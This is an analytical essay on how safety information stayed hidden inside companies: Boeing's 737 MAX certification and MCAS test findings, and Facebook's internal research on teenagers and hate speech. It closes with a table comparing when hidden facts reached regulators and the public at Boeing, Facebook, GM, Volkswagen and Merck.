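The FAA must approve an aircraft before a manufacturer can sell it in the United States, but the agency delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. These employees, called authorised representatives, check designs against the rules on the FAA's behalf. Boeing paid and supervised about 1,500 of them. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers.

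The FAA delegated a growing share of the certification work to Boeing as the MAX neared approval. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA at first kept the review of some MCAS safety documents for itself, but later delegated that too.

Regulators around the world delegate in this way because a manufacturer's engineers know the product best. The FAA had done it for more than 50 years, and US airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. Under an older system, company engineers who worked on the FAA's behalf dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under a new system that the FAA began introducing in 2005, Boeing appointed its own representatives, and its managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's specialists. This saved the agency time, but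 an employee officially representing the FAA could know something alarming without the FAA finding out.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the House committee. Leverkuhn and Teal knew of the survey but told the committee's staff that they did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

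### The 10-second test

In November 2012, more than three years before the redesign, Boeing tested MCAS failures in a flight simulator. When the software activated when it should not have, a company test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a failure within four seconds.

From 2015 to 2018, Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal MCAS requirements documents, and at least four authorised representatives knew about it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. Boeing confirmed that it had no record of sharing the documents with the agency and said that it had not been required to. The committee called Boeing's silence "inexcusable" but agreed that no rule required the company to disclose the finding.

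The test involved one pilot in one simulator, so it can't show how long pilots usually take to respond. Boeing's later documents refer to a "slow reaction time scenario (> 10 seconds)", which could mean either that the pilot was slow or that the engineers were testing the effects of a slow response. The committee also had an email about the test from 1 November 2012, which it took to mean that the pilot was slow.

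On either reading, Boeing knew that the aircraft's safety depended on a quick response, even with the weaker version of MCAS. A test pilot is also likely to be better prepared for a failure than an airline crew dealing with several alarms at once. Seeing the result would have given the FAA a specific reason to question the four-second assumption.

An airline with a suitable simulator might have found this out by repeating the test, but only if it had known the system existed. The committee published one of Boeing's documents with the record of a hearing held on 30 October 2019, almost seven years after the test.

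### What different FAA offices knew about the redesign

Boeing did tell the FAA that MCAS existed. The question is what it told the agency about it, and which people it told.

In May 2013 a group of Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and more pilot training. An entry in the company's tracking database read, "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". The group agreed to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe the system to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moves the stabiliser automatically. One of Boeing's authorised representatives agreed with this approach.

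Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines required it to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA made pilots of the older 737 train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

In a September 2020 letter, Boeing's lawyers replied that the company had repeatedly named MCAS to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had called it "new". Describing MCAS as part of the speed trim system was also technically accurate. But the letter quoted the half of the 2013 record about keeping the name and omitted the half about what to tell outsiders.

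The 2016 redesign is a more serious matter. On 30 March, hours after the programme's leaders approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, whom a jury later acquitted of fraud, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA agreed. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two events. By then, knowledge of the redesign inside the FAA depended on where people worked:

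| FAA office | Its job on the MAX | When it learned of the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Pilot training; agreed to remove MCAS from the manual | After the Lion Air crash |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Oversaw Boeing's certification work | After the Lion Air crash |
| Aircraft Certification Office | Flight tests | In 2016, because the change affected its tests |

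The FAA's test pilots knew and did not tell their colleagues, so the agency was partly responsible for this failure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities that the FAA commissioned after the crashes, concluded that the agency was "not completely unaware" of MCAS but had received information about it in fragments, through disconnected groups. The panel thought that staff with all the information would probably have demanded a formal paper on this new use of the stabiliser. It thought the paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots use to hold the nose up.

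Of the four facts, this is the only one for which investigators found that Boeing had left out paperwork on the change itself. Nine days after the second crash, the Secretary of Transportation asked the department's inspector general to trace the certification history, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022). AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that the inspector general faulted Boeing for not submitting certification documents on the changes to MCAS, including its much greater power to lower the nose. The inspector general also found that government staff involved in the flight tests had heard about the changes but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft had not, according to Courthouse News.

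### The warning that worked on fewer than one aircraft in five

An alert called AOA Disagree tells pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors give different readings. It was supposed to be standard on every MAX. But the software tied it to an optional display that most airlines had not bought, so more than 80% of the fleet lacked a working alert.

Boeing tested this software in July 2015 without noticing the fault. It discovered the fault in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service, and decided not to correct it until 2020, when it planned to introduce a new version of the aircraft. An authorised representative agreed to the delay and did not inform the FAA. Boeing drafted a notice to its customers but never sent it, and the software's supplier believed the customers already knew. A year after discovering the fault, Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that explained how the alert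 was meant to work but did not mention that it didn't work that way on Lion Air's aircraft. Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault by the time of the first crash.

A working alert might not have saved either flight. The pilots would have learned from it that a sensor was probably wrong, but not that software was using that sensor to move the tail. The alert might have been more useful to the mechanics in the day between the two Lion Air flights.

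In July 2019 Dan Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the House committee that safety regulations did not require the alert, but that once the FAA had approved a design that included it, every MAX Boeing built had to have a working one. The aircraft therefore did not conform to their certificate. When the committee reported in September 2020, however, it knew of no FAA action to penalise Boeing.

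Boeing's legal duty depended on what was in the approved documents, and only loosely on how dangerous a fact was. Boeing had to make sure that an alert worked because it was in the approved design, even though nobody classed it as critical to safety. It did not have to report the simulator finding that an MCAS failure could be catastrophic if a pilot responded slowly.

### Warnings before the crashes, and testimony after them

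Several engineers asked the right questions years before anyone died. Boeing's records preserve them, so there is no need to rely on anybody's memory:

- In 2012, engineers sketched a cockpit light to show that MCAS had failed to activate. Boeing dropped it and used the existing Speed Trim warning instead.
- In February 2013, an engineer proposed synthetic airspeed, a computer estimate of speed against which to check the aircraft's sensors. Boeing's 787 already had it. Managers refused because of the cost, and because it might have led to simulator training.
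- In December 2015, an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures".
- In June 2016, after a test flight on which MCAS kept countering the pilot, a representative raised both the repeated activations and the effect of faulty sensor data.

After the same flight, another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, except that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input" and gradually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. This is close to what happened on both flights that crashed. Boeing reviewed the representative's concern, found "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. Nobody reported the concern to the FAA, and the House committee found no specific rule that required anyone to do so.

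These engineers raised only a possible weakness, and their colleagues gave them an answer, which is how engineering reviews normally work. Any large aircraft programme will produce many such exchanges about problems that turn out not to matter. It is still hard to see why nobody considered the four concerns together with the 2012 test, since each made the others more worrying.

The engineer who proposed synthetic airspeed later made a formal complaint about Boeing's refusal. Newspapers reported the complaint in October 2019, after both crashes. It is an account given after the fact, but Boeing's emails from 2013 confirm both the proposal and the refusal. The emails can't confirm that synthetic airspeed would have prevented the crashes.

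In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory near Seattle that built the MAX, emailed the head of the 737 programme to warn that pressure to meet the production schedule was harming quality and safety. "Frankly right now all my internal warning bells are going off," he wrote, adding that he was reluctant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. The two met in July, but Boeing continued to speed up production. The Lion Air aircraft crashed in October.

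The email proves that Pierson gave the warning before the crashes. But the warning was about how Boeing was building aircraft, not the design of MCAS, so Pierson did not predict the crashes. The best-known part of the story comes from Pierson's testimony to Congress in December 2019, which said that the manager answered a suggestion to halt production with "The military is not a profit-making organization".

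In February 2017, a month before the agency certified the MAX, three unions representing FAA staff also warned managers in a report against a plan to move engineers from early reviews to later audits. The unions argued that a company with a strong financial incentive would not always judge its own compliance correctly, and that unsafe designs would end up on many passenger aircraft. They did not mention MCAS, but they described the weakness in the system quite well.

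More whistleblowers came forward after the second crash, and the Senate Commerce Committee began hearing from them in April 2019. Its staff later concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, and that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review. These tests took place after the crashes, while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. These disclosures, like the engineer Sam Salehpour's later claims about the 787, may be important, but they reveal little about what people knew before the crashes.

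### The FAA's own forecast

The FAA also kept safety information secret after the Lion Air crash. On 7 November 2018 it sent airlines an emergency directive that did not mention MCAS. Boeing described the system to the airlines three days later, after they had asked for more information. In early December the FAA estimated that if nobody fixed the software, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

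The agency did not publish this estimate, and the MAX kept flying. The public learned of the estimate a year later, on 11 December 2019, when the House committee disclosed it at a hearing.

The estimate covered several decades and thousands of aircraft, most of which Boeing had not yet built, and it assumed that the fault would remain. It doesn't mean that the FAA expected another crash within weeks. With only a few hundred aircraft in service, the expected number of crashes was far lower for the few months that a software update might take. The FAA could also hope that pilots who had read the directive would respond correctly. Airlines, pilots' unions and foreign regulators might have weighed the figure differently, but they had no chance to do so. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed about three months after the estimate. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union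 and Canada had acted.

The agency had also not disclosed a dispute over the MAX's rudder cable, which fragments from an exploding engine could cut. At least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, thought the design did not meet the regulations. Managers overruled them and certified the aircraft. The chairs of the House committee and its aviation subcommittee made their concerns public in November 2019. Managers are entitled to overrule specialists, and the dispute had nothing to do with either crash. But someone outside the FAA who looked up the aircraft's certificate would not have known that so many of the agency's experts had objected.

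### Breaking no rule

Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification of the MAX complied with FAA regulations. In Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020), the senior Republicans on the House committee and its aviation subcommittee similarly said the inspector general's timeline showed that the FAA had followed the process in place at the time, and that its decisions rested on assumptions that now needed re-examining. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2020) presented the timeline as information, without drawing such a general conclusion, and left its recommendations for later reports.

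The defence is too broad, because the aircraft with the non-working alert did not conform to the approved design, and the inspector general found that documents on the stronger MCAS were missing. But the defence does hold for the 10-second test and the engineers' concerns. The committee's Democratic staff accepted this, writing that the representatives had not always violated FAA regulations or guidance by staying silent. They argued, however, that if an aircraft that met the rules could crash twice in five months, something was badly wrong with the rules.

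This part of the case is the most awkward for anyone trying to judge a company by its compliance record. A reporting rule can cover only what its writers thought to ask for, and nobody had thought to ask manufacturers for every simulator result that ended badly. An auditor checking whether Boeing had submitted everything the rules required might have caught the missing MCAS documents and still not learned of the test. The FAA could remain unaware of it without any conspiracy among Boeing's employees, as long as each of them did only what the procedures required.

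### The 2020 law

In December 2020 Congress tried to close this gap with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that moves critical flight controls without a pilot's command, and about any failure they have concluded would be hazardous or catastrophic. This rule would probably have covered the 10-second result. The Act also gives the FAA a say in who serves as a representative, forbids managers to interfere with representatives' work for the agency, and extends whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers.

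Someone at the manufacturer still has to reach the conclusion that triggers the duty to disclose, just as chemical companies decide for themselves whether a risk is substantial. Boeing could have argued that the failure was catastrophic only if pilots reacted slowly, and that the official assumption was that they would react in four seconds.

Two months later, a second inspector general's report found that limits in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). The inspector general thought that "much work remains", as Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. The FAA still delegates some certification work to Boeing, and has begun to return some of the authority it took from the company after the crashes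 and later problems with production quality. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume certifying finished MAX and 787 aircraft as safe, in alternate weeks, according to Jalopnik's *Judge Allows DOJ To Drop Criminal Charges Against Boeing Over Fatal Crashes*. This certification is a check on each finished aircraft and is separate from approval of the design.

### A criminal case that ended without a trial of Boeing

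The Department of Justice charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, summarises the allegation as two employees intentionally misleading the FAA about changes to MCAS. It would have been much harder to prosecute Boeing just for not disclosing a simulator test that nobody had asked to see.

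On the day they charged Boeing, prosecutors filed an agreement not to pursue the case as long as the company met certain conditions, and Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts in question. In May 2024, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but according to Fortune (2025) the deal fell through when Judge Reed O'Connor did not approve it.

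The Justice Department and Boeing reached a new agreement on 29 May 2025, and this time the department agreed not to prosecute. Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families and safety measures, and would choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. It also had to admit to conspiring to obstruct the FAA, according to Flying's *Judge Approves DOJ’s Motion to Drop Case Against Boeing*. The government argued that a trial might end in an acquittal and no further punishment.

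Judge O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025. He agreed with the families' lawyers that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", as FlightGlobal reported, but saw no legal basis for refusing it. Some of the families appealed a week later. On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that it had no power to review whether dropping the charge was in the public interest. The government can bring the charge again if Boeing breaks the new agreement.

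A trial of Boeing might have made more of its records and witness testimony public, and civil suits may still do so. Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case* reports that in 2026, Norwegian Air subsidiaries that accuse Boeing of overstating the MAX's safety asked a federal judge to order a former executive to testify about what Boeing's top leaders heard while the company was developing the aircraft.

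## Facebook's internal research and harm that only the operator could measure

Outsiders could not have repeated some of the research that Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied before leaving the company in 2021, even if they had known what to look for. The company, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, had logs of what its users saw and did. It could also change Facebook or its photo-sharing app, Instagram, for some users and compare them with the rest. In Boeing's case, an airline with a suitable simulator could have repeated the 10-second test if it had known that MCAS existed.

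In her written Senate testimony, *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), Haugen contrasted Facebook with the tobacco industry. When cigarette makers said that filters made smoking safer, scientists could test the claim themselves and show that it was wrong. Facebook gives each user a different feed, and only the company knows how it selects the content. Haugen compared Facebook's regulators to a transport department that could watch cars on the road but not crash-test them.

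This is a good description of some of the leaked research, but not of the survey result that made the leak famous.

### What Haugen copied, and who received it

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 and worked on political misinformation, then counter-espionage. According to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, she secretly copied tens of thousands of internal documents before she left in May 2021. The documents included research studies, presentations, strategy memos and staff discussions.

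Haugen's lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors. Her worry about children was relevant to the SEC because a listed company must not mislead its shareholders. Just Security explains that the law also forbids companies to retaliate against people who report to the SEC. The lawyers also gave Congress redacted copies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower's power* (2021) reports that a group of 17 American news organisations reviewed these. The Wall Street Journal had already published the first stories in September, and Haugen testified to the Senate on 5 October.

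During the hearing, a Facebook spokesman pointed out that Haugen had not worked on child safety or Instagram. This mattered less because the evidence did not depend on her memory. Facebook had published two of the main presentations on 29 September, with notes on each slide, so the dispute was about what the research meant rather than whether it existed.

Facebook's researchers shared those two presentations inside the company in October and November 2019, just under two years before the public heard of them. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that in the meantime the company did not give its research to academics or lawmakers who asked for it. In March 2021 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that the research he had seen suggested that using social apps to connect with people could be good for mental health.

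### One in three of which girls?

The campaign group Fairplay summarised six of the leaked studies in Fairplay's *Research on Instagram and teens*. Four of them included large surveys about well-being:

| Date | Who took part | Method |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | About 2,500 teenagers in the US and UK | Online survey, plus focus groups with 40 teenagers |
| November 2019 | 22,410 Instagram users, teenagers and adults, in several countries | Survey about difficult experiences in the past 30 days |
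| March and April 2020 | About 100,000 people in nine countries, 15,000 of whom answered again later | Survey combined with records of what people did and saw on Instagram |
| February 2021 | 50,590 people in ten countries | Survey about comparing one's appearance with other people's |

One of Haugen's complaints to the SEC stated that 13.5% of teenage girls on Instagram reported that the app made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse, and that 17% reported that it made eating problems such as anorexia worse. The complaint also quoted the title of a slide, "We make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls."

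The slide came from the November 2019 survey. Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* explains how the survey worked:

1. Each person answered yes or no to six questions, picked at random, about whether they had recently had a particular bad experience. It could have happened anywhere, not just on Instagram.
2. Anyone who answered yes at least once got follow-up questions about one of those experiences.
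3. The follow-up asked whether Instagram had made the experience better or worse, or had had no impact.

The survey therefore asked a girl about Instagram's effect on her body image only if she had already reported a body image problem. Science News Explores' *Did Facebook put Instagram profits ahead of teen safety?* describes all three figures correctly. Nearly a third of girls with body image problems thought Instagram had made them feel worse, as did about one in six of those with eating problems and one in eight of those who had thought about suicide.

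Suppose, for example, that 300 out of 1,000 teenage girls have a body image problem, and 100 of them say that Instagram makes it worse. That is one in three of the girls with the problem, but one in ten of all the girls. If 600 girls had the problem and a third of them said the same, it would be one in five of all the girls. According to Fairplay, more than half of the users in the real survey reported body image problems. If this was also true of the teenage girls, more than one in six of them would have said that Instagram made the problem worse, which is well below one in three but still a lot of girls.

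The sample was also small. Fewer than 150 teenage girls across six countries answered the question about Instagram and body image. Facebook did not choose them at random, and even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points either way for a result of one in three.

Another widely reported pair of figures shrinks much more when all the teenagers surveyed are counted. The Wall Street Journal wrote that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram. These figures came from the October 2019 survey and were based on only 16 people, about 0.6% of the teenagers surveyed. According to Facebook's notes on the slide, the calculation left out everyone who had reported no problems or said that none of their problems had started on Instagram. Fairplay insisted that nobody had misrepresented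 the research, but its own summary gave 13% and 6% as shares of all British and American teenagers.

### Facebook's reply

Raychoudhury (2021), Facebook's head of research, gave the company's answer in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*. On 11 of the 12 issues on the slide, girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram made it better than worse. Among lonely girls, for example, 51% said better and 13% said worse. The exception was body image, where 22% said better and 45.5% said it made no difference, which leaves 32.5% who said worse. Raychoudhury also stressed that the surveys did not measure cause and effect.

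Both points are accurate, but they undermine each other. If a girl's opinion is poor evidence that Instagram harms her body image, it is equally poor evidence that Instagram relieves her loneliness. Counting the issues also treats a small benefit for many girls and a serious harm to a few as if they cancelled out.

Independent researchers mostly agreed with Facebook about the limits of the surveys. The psychologist Candice Odgers said in NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think* (2021) that most teenagers, if asked, will say social media harms them, partly because adults keep telling them so. Odgers and colleagues compared young people's use of technology with measures of their well-being and found almost no connection. The psychologist Laurence Steinberg noted that Facebook had no comparison group of teenagers who didn't use Instagram.

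The surveys are weak evidence that Instagram harms girls, but much better evidence that Facebook had a reason to investigate further and that its own staff thought so. Facebook's researchers wrote "we make body image issues worse" for colleagues who could change the product.

### What outsiders could and could not measure

Anyone who can pay for a survey can ask teenage girls how Instagram makes them feel. For a study published in 2021, Vicky Rideout, an independent researcher, asked a nationally representative sample of young people how social media affected them when they were depressed, stressed or anxious. Of those who answered, 43% said it usually made them feel better and 17% said worse. Brown (2021), in *Facebook has known for a year and a half*, argued that people who study teenagers and social media hadn't needed a suppressed study to learn about the harms. By the three-step test,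 then, girls' opinions of Instagram were not insider-held, but the fact that Facebook had collected such opinions and seen the results was.

Outsiders can run some experiments. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, and found that they became slightly happier. But the experiment only compared using Facebook with not using it, so it could not show which part of the product causes harm, and an engineer or regulator would need to know that.

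The study of March and April 2020 gave better evidence about Instagram's design than the "1 in 3" figure. Facebook's researchers matched survey answers with records of how long people spent on different parts of Instagram, how many likes they saw on posts and how often celebrities appeared in their feeds. They also had a test, called Daisy, in which hiding like counts reduced negative comparison with other people by about 2%. This suggests that like counts had a small effect.

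According to Context, a Facebook researcher estimated that 70% of reported "adult/minor exploitation" on the platform could be traced to People You May Know, a feature that suggests new contacts. An outsider could discover that an adult had contacted a child, but would need Facebook's records to learn that the feature had suggested one to the other.

### Three ways to count hate speech

The leaked figures on hate speech are a clearer case of a company telling the public something different from what it knew. In October 2020, Zuckerberg told the Senate that Facebook was proactively identifying "about 94 percent of the hate speech we ended up taking down". According to a document from March 2021, the company took any action on perhaps 3–5% of hate speech. In another document, staff estimated the share at about 2% and expected that raising it above 10–20% in the near future would be very hard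 without a major change of strategy.

These figures measure different things, and Facebook preferred a third:

| Measure | Definition | Facebook's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate | Share of removed hate speech that the company found before a user reported it | 94% in 2020, over 97% in 2021 |
| Removal rate | Share of all hate speech on the platform that the company removed | About 2–5%, internal estimates |
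| Prevalence | Share of all content views that were views of hate speech | 0.05% in 2021 |

As an invented example, suppose users post 1,000 hateful messages. Facebook removes 40, and its software found 38 of those before anyone complained. Its proactive rate is 95% (38 of 40), and its removal rate is 4% (40 of 1,000).

Giansiracusa (2021), in *Facebook Hides Its Hate Speech Problem*, criticised both sides. Haugen's lawyers were wrong to tell the SEC that Facebook's statements were false, because Zuckerberg had described the 94% figure accurately. But Giansiracusa thought Facebook had deceived the public by constantly advertising a number that doesn't measure how much hate speech remains. Rochefort and Rogoff (2021), in *Cross-checking Facebook*, similarly called the public and internal figures "not technically contradictory".

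Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) publicly defined the proactive rate almost a year before the leak. A careful reader could have worked out that the removal rate was missing, but not that it was below 5%. The omission mattered in 2021, when shareholders proposed a review of how Facebook dealt with false and divisive content. The company called the review unnecessary, partly because of its high proactive rate.

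Rosen (2021), a Facebook vice-president, conceded in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He argued that prevalence was the better measure because it counts what people actually see. This defence is reasonable, since Facebook shows some suspect posts to fewer people instead of deleting them, and a removal rate doesn't capture that. But prevalence is an average over everyone, and hate speech is concentrated in particular communities. A tiny percentage can also mean regular exposure. At 0.05%, someone who looks at 2,000 items a week will on average see one hateful one.

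Outsiders would have needed a random sample of everything people posted and saw, including in private groups, and a record of what Facebook had removed to check any of this. The company did not publish such data. It had committed to having the accounting firm EY audit its figures, but an audit can only check the measures a company chooses to report.

News reports conflict on whether the jury in a September 2026 trial in New Mexico found Facebook's statements about harmful content deceptive. Schuettler (2026), in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*, reports that the jury found deception about privacy but did not think the state had proved that Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* includes hate speech and misinformation among the subjects of 26 wilful lies.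 Schuettler writes that Facebook argued it removes 99% of content that violates its standards. If this is another proactive rate, people are still confusing that rate with the share of violating content removed, five years after the leak.

### Béjar's survey of bad experiences

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook who had returned as a consultant, thought the company should ask people what had happened to them instead of counting rule-breaking posts. In 2021 its researchers surveyed about 238,000 Instagram users. Among those aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the app in the previous seven days. Béjar emailed Zuckerberg and other executives about the problem on the day Haugen testified, and told a Senate subcommittee about it in November 2023.

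This survey also relied on what teenagers reported, but its question was easier to answer. A 14-year-old may not know whether Instagram is making her depressed, but she probably knows whether a stranger has sent her a sexual message. The 13% is a share of all users of that age who took the survey, not only those who already had a problem.

Outsiders could test for this danger without Meta's data. After Béjar came forward, investigators for New Mexico's attorney general created accounts that seemed to belong to children, and child predators contacted them. Two men were arrested at a motel in May 2024 after allegedly arriving to meet a 12-year-old girl whose account was one of the fakes, according to SFist's *Meta and Google Found Liable in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). The investigation showed that predators could find children on the platform, but not how often they did, which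 Béjar's survey had tried to estimate.

### What the lawsuits added

Dozens of child safety lawsuits against Meta drew heavily on documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, Context reports, and the plaintiffs then used discovery to get many more. In the Vioxx case, lawsuits exposed Merck's internal documents without the help of a whistleblower from the company.

Some of the evidence in a lawsuit by school districts against Meta was stronger than anything in the leak. In November 2025, Reuters reported on a newly unsealed filing by the districts that described Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Facebook and the survey company Nielsen had people stop using Facebook for a week. Those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. The school districts alleged that Meta then cancelled further work and blamed the result on negative media coverage.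 Meta said it had ended the study because the method was flawed.

Unlike the Instagram surveys, this study was designed to measure cause and effect. The filing contrasted it with Meta's statement to Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. The contrast is a little unfair, because the study was about Facebook users in general. Allcott and colleagues published a similar finding the same year, so outsiders could learn that quitting Facebook makes people feel slightly better, but not that Meta had also found evidence of this and stopped studying the question.

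Juries saw more documents in 2026. In Los Angeles, lawyers for a 20-year-old woman presented records in which Zuckerberg and other executives described efforts to attract children and teenagers and keep them on Meta's platforms. The jury ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Meta's share was $4.2 million. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found against Meta in the case that followed Béjar's account. Newsday reports that those jurors had to consider whether specific public statements by Zuckerberg and two other executives were misleading. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts. The Los Angeles jury decided who was responsible for one woman's problems, so its verdict is weak evidence of how many other people have been harmed.

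In August 2026, four states took Meta to trial in a federal court in Oakland, California. They accused it of hiding its research, and the court heard about an internal document that described teenagers as "hooked", according to The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026). About a week later, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The trial was due to last until early October, so the public missed several weeks of evidence and testimony because of the settlement.

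But the settlement requires Meta to bring in an independent auditor, which a verdict might not have done. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports that the auditor will have "expansive access to information and resources" and may communicate with the attorneys general. Court documents reveal only what a company has already chosen to measure and write down, whereas the auditor may be able to examine logs and experiments that have never been available to outsiders, depending on how broadly the parties read "expansive access".

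### Do leaks make companies stop looking?

Research that helps a company fix its product can also embarrass it in the press and cost it money in court. Raychoudhury explained that Facebook's slides deliberately highlighted the worst results so that teams would know what to improve. A company that expects its slides to leak may write blander ones, or do no research at all. Wagner's point that chemical companies are often better off not knowing applies here too.

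The best evidence that this has happened comes from Meta's virtual-reality business. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that current and former employees had given Congress documents about research on children's safety in virtual reality. The employees alleged that after Haugen's leak, Meta's lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes block such research. In November 2021, lawyers advised researchers on how to handle sensitive topics, for example by involving a lawyer so that legal privilege would protect their communications. Privilege could keep findings from courts as well as journalists.

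Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his little brother, who was under ten, in virtual reality. According to Sattizahn, a manager then ordered the deletion of the recording and the written record of what the teenager had said. If this is true, the teenager's account survives only in the memories of those present.

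Meta denied suppressing research and said that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022. That makes a complete halt to research unlikely, but lawyers could still have influenced what researchers were allowed to ask and write, which was the employees' main complaint.

The leak is not to blame for all of this. If the school districts are right about Project Mercury, Meta was already dropping unwelcome research in 2020. Lawsuits discourage such research in much the same way as leaks, and at Meta the two effects are hard to separate because the leak led to lawsuits. Any loss is more likely to fall on users, because Meta's own engineers may no longer find out what is wrong with the product. The public would not have seen the research anyway, since Facebook had refused to share it.

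### Giving researchers the data

A company's decision to stop researching a question would matter less if outsiders could study it with the same data. Meta has sometimes allowed this. For the 2020 US election, it let academics design experiments that changed what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. Michael Wagner, the political communication scholar whom Meta invited to observe the project, called it "independence by permission", because Meta's staff handled the raw data and the company could decide whether to allow such research again.

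The European Union's Digital Services Act makes part of this permission a duty for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must give approved researchers access to internal data for studies of systemic risks, which include harm to children and to people's mental health. Researchers apply to a national regulator and must show that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides.

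Detailed rules for this took effect on 29 October 2025. They give examples of data researchers might request, including what individual users have seen, how the platform moderates content and test results for new features. With these data, outsiders could probably have estimated Facebook's removal rate for hate speech and checked the effect of hiding like counts.

Under the Act, researchers can ask for the results of an experiment that Meta has run, but they cannot make it run a new one. They also have to know roughly what to ask for, and nobody outside Meta could have requested Project Mercury by name in 2020. The Act also gives researchers a right of access to public posts, but enforcement has been slow even there. In October 2025, more than two years after the largest platforms first had to comply, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome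 for researchers to get this data.

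## How hidden safety information came out, and how late

Facebook's surveys of teenagers took just under two years to reach the public, and Boeing's 10-second test took almost seven. The table also covers a General Motors (GM) ignition switch that could disable a car's airbags, Volkswagen software that cheated emissions tests, and Vioxx. Each row tracks a single fact because each company learned many things at different times.

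| Fact | First documented inside | Regulator informed | Public informed | Product changed | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx: threefold death rate | April 2001 | 2003 (data only) | September 2005 | September 2004 | Discovery |
| 737 MAX: 10-second test | November 2012 | No date known | October 2019 | March 2019 (grounded) | Congressional inquiry |
| Facebook: survey on girls' body image | November 2019 | 2021 | September 2021 | No clear date | Voluntary insider disclosure |
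| GM: switch can disable airbags | Spring 2012 (disputed) | February 2014 | February 2014 | April 2006 (new cars), February 2014 (recall) | Lawsuit, then mandatory report |
| Volkswagen: test-cheating software | 2006 | August 2015 | September 2015 | September 2015 (sales stopped) | Independent detection, then admission |

The information came out mainly through an insider's voluntary disclosure in only one of the five cases. The delay before the public found out ranged from about 20 months at GM to almost nine years at Volkswagen, but GM's would be the longest if counted from when the company first learned that the switch was weak.

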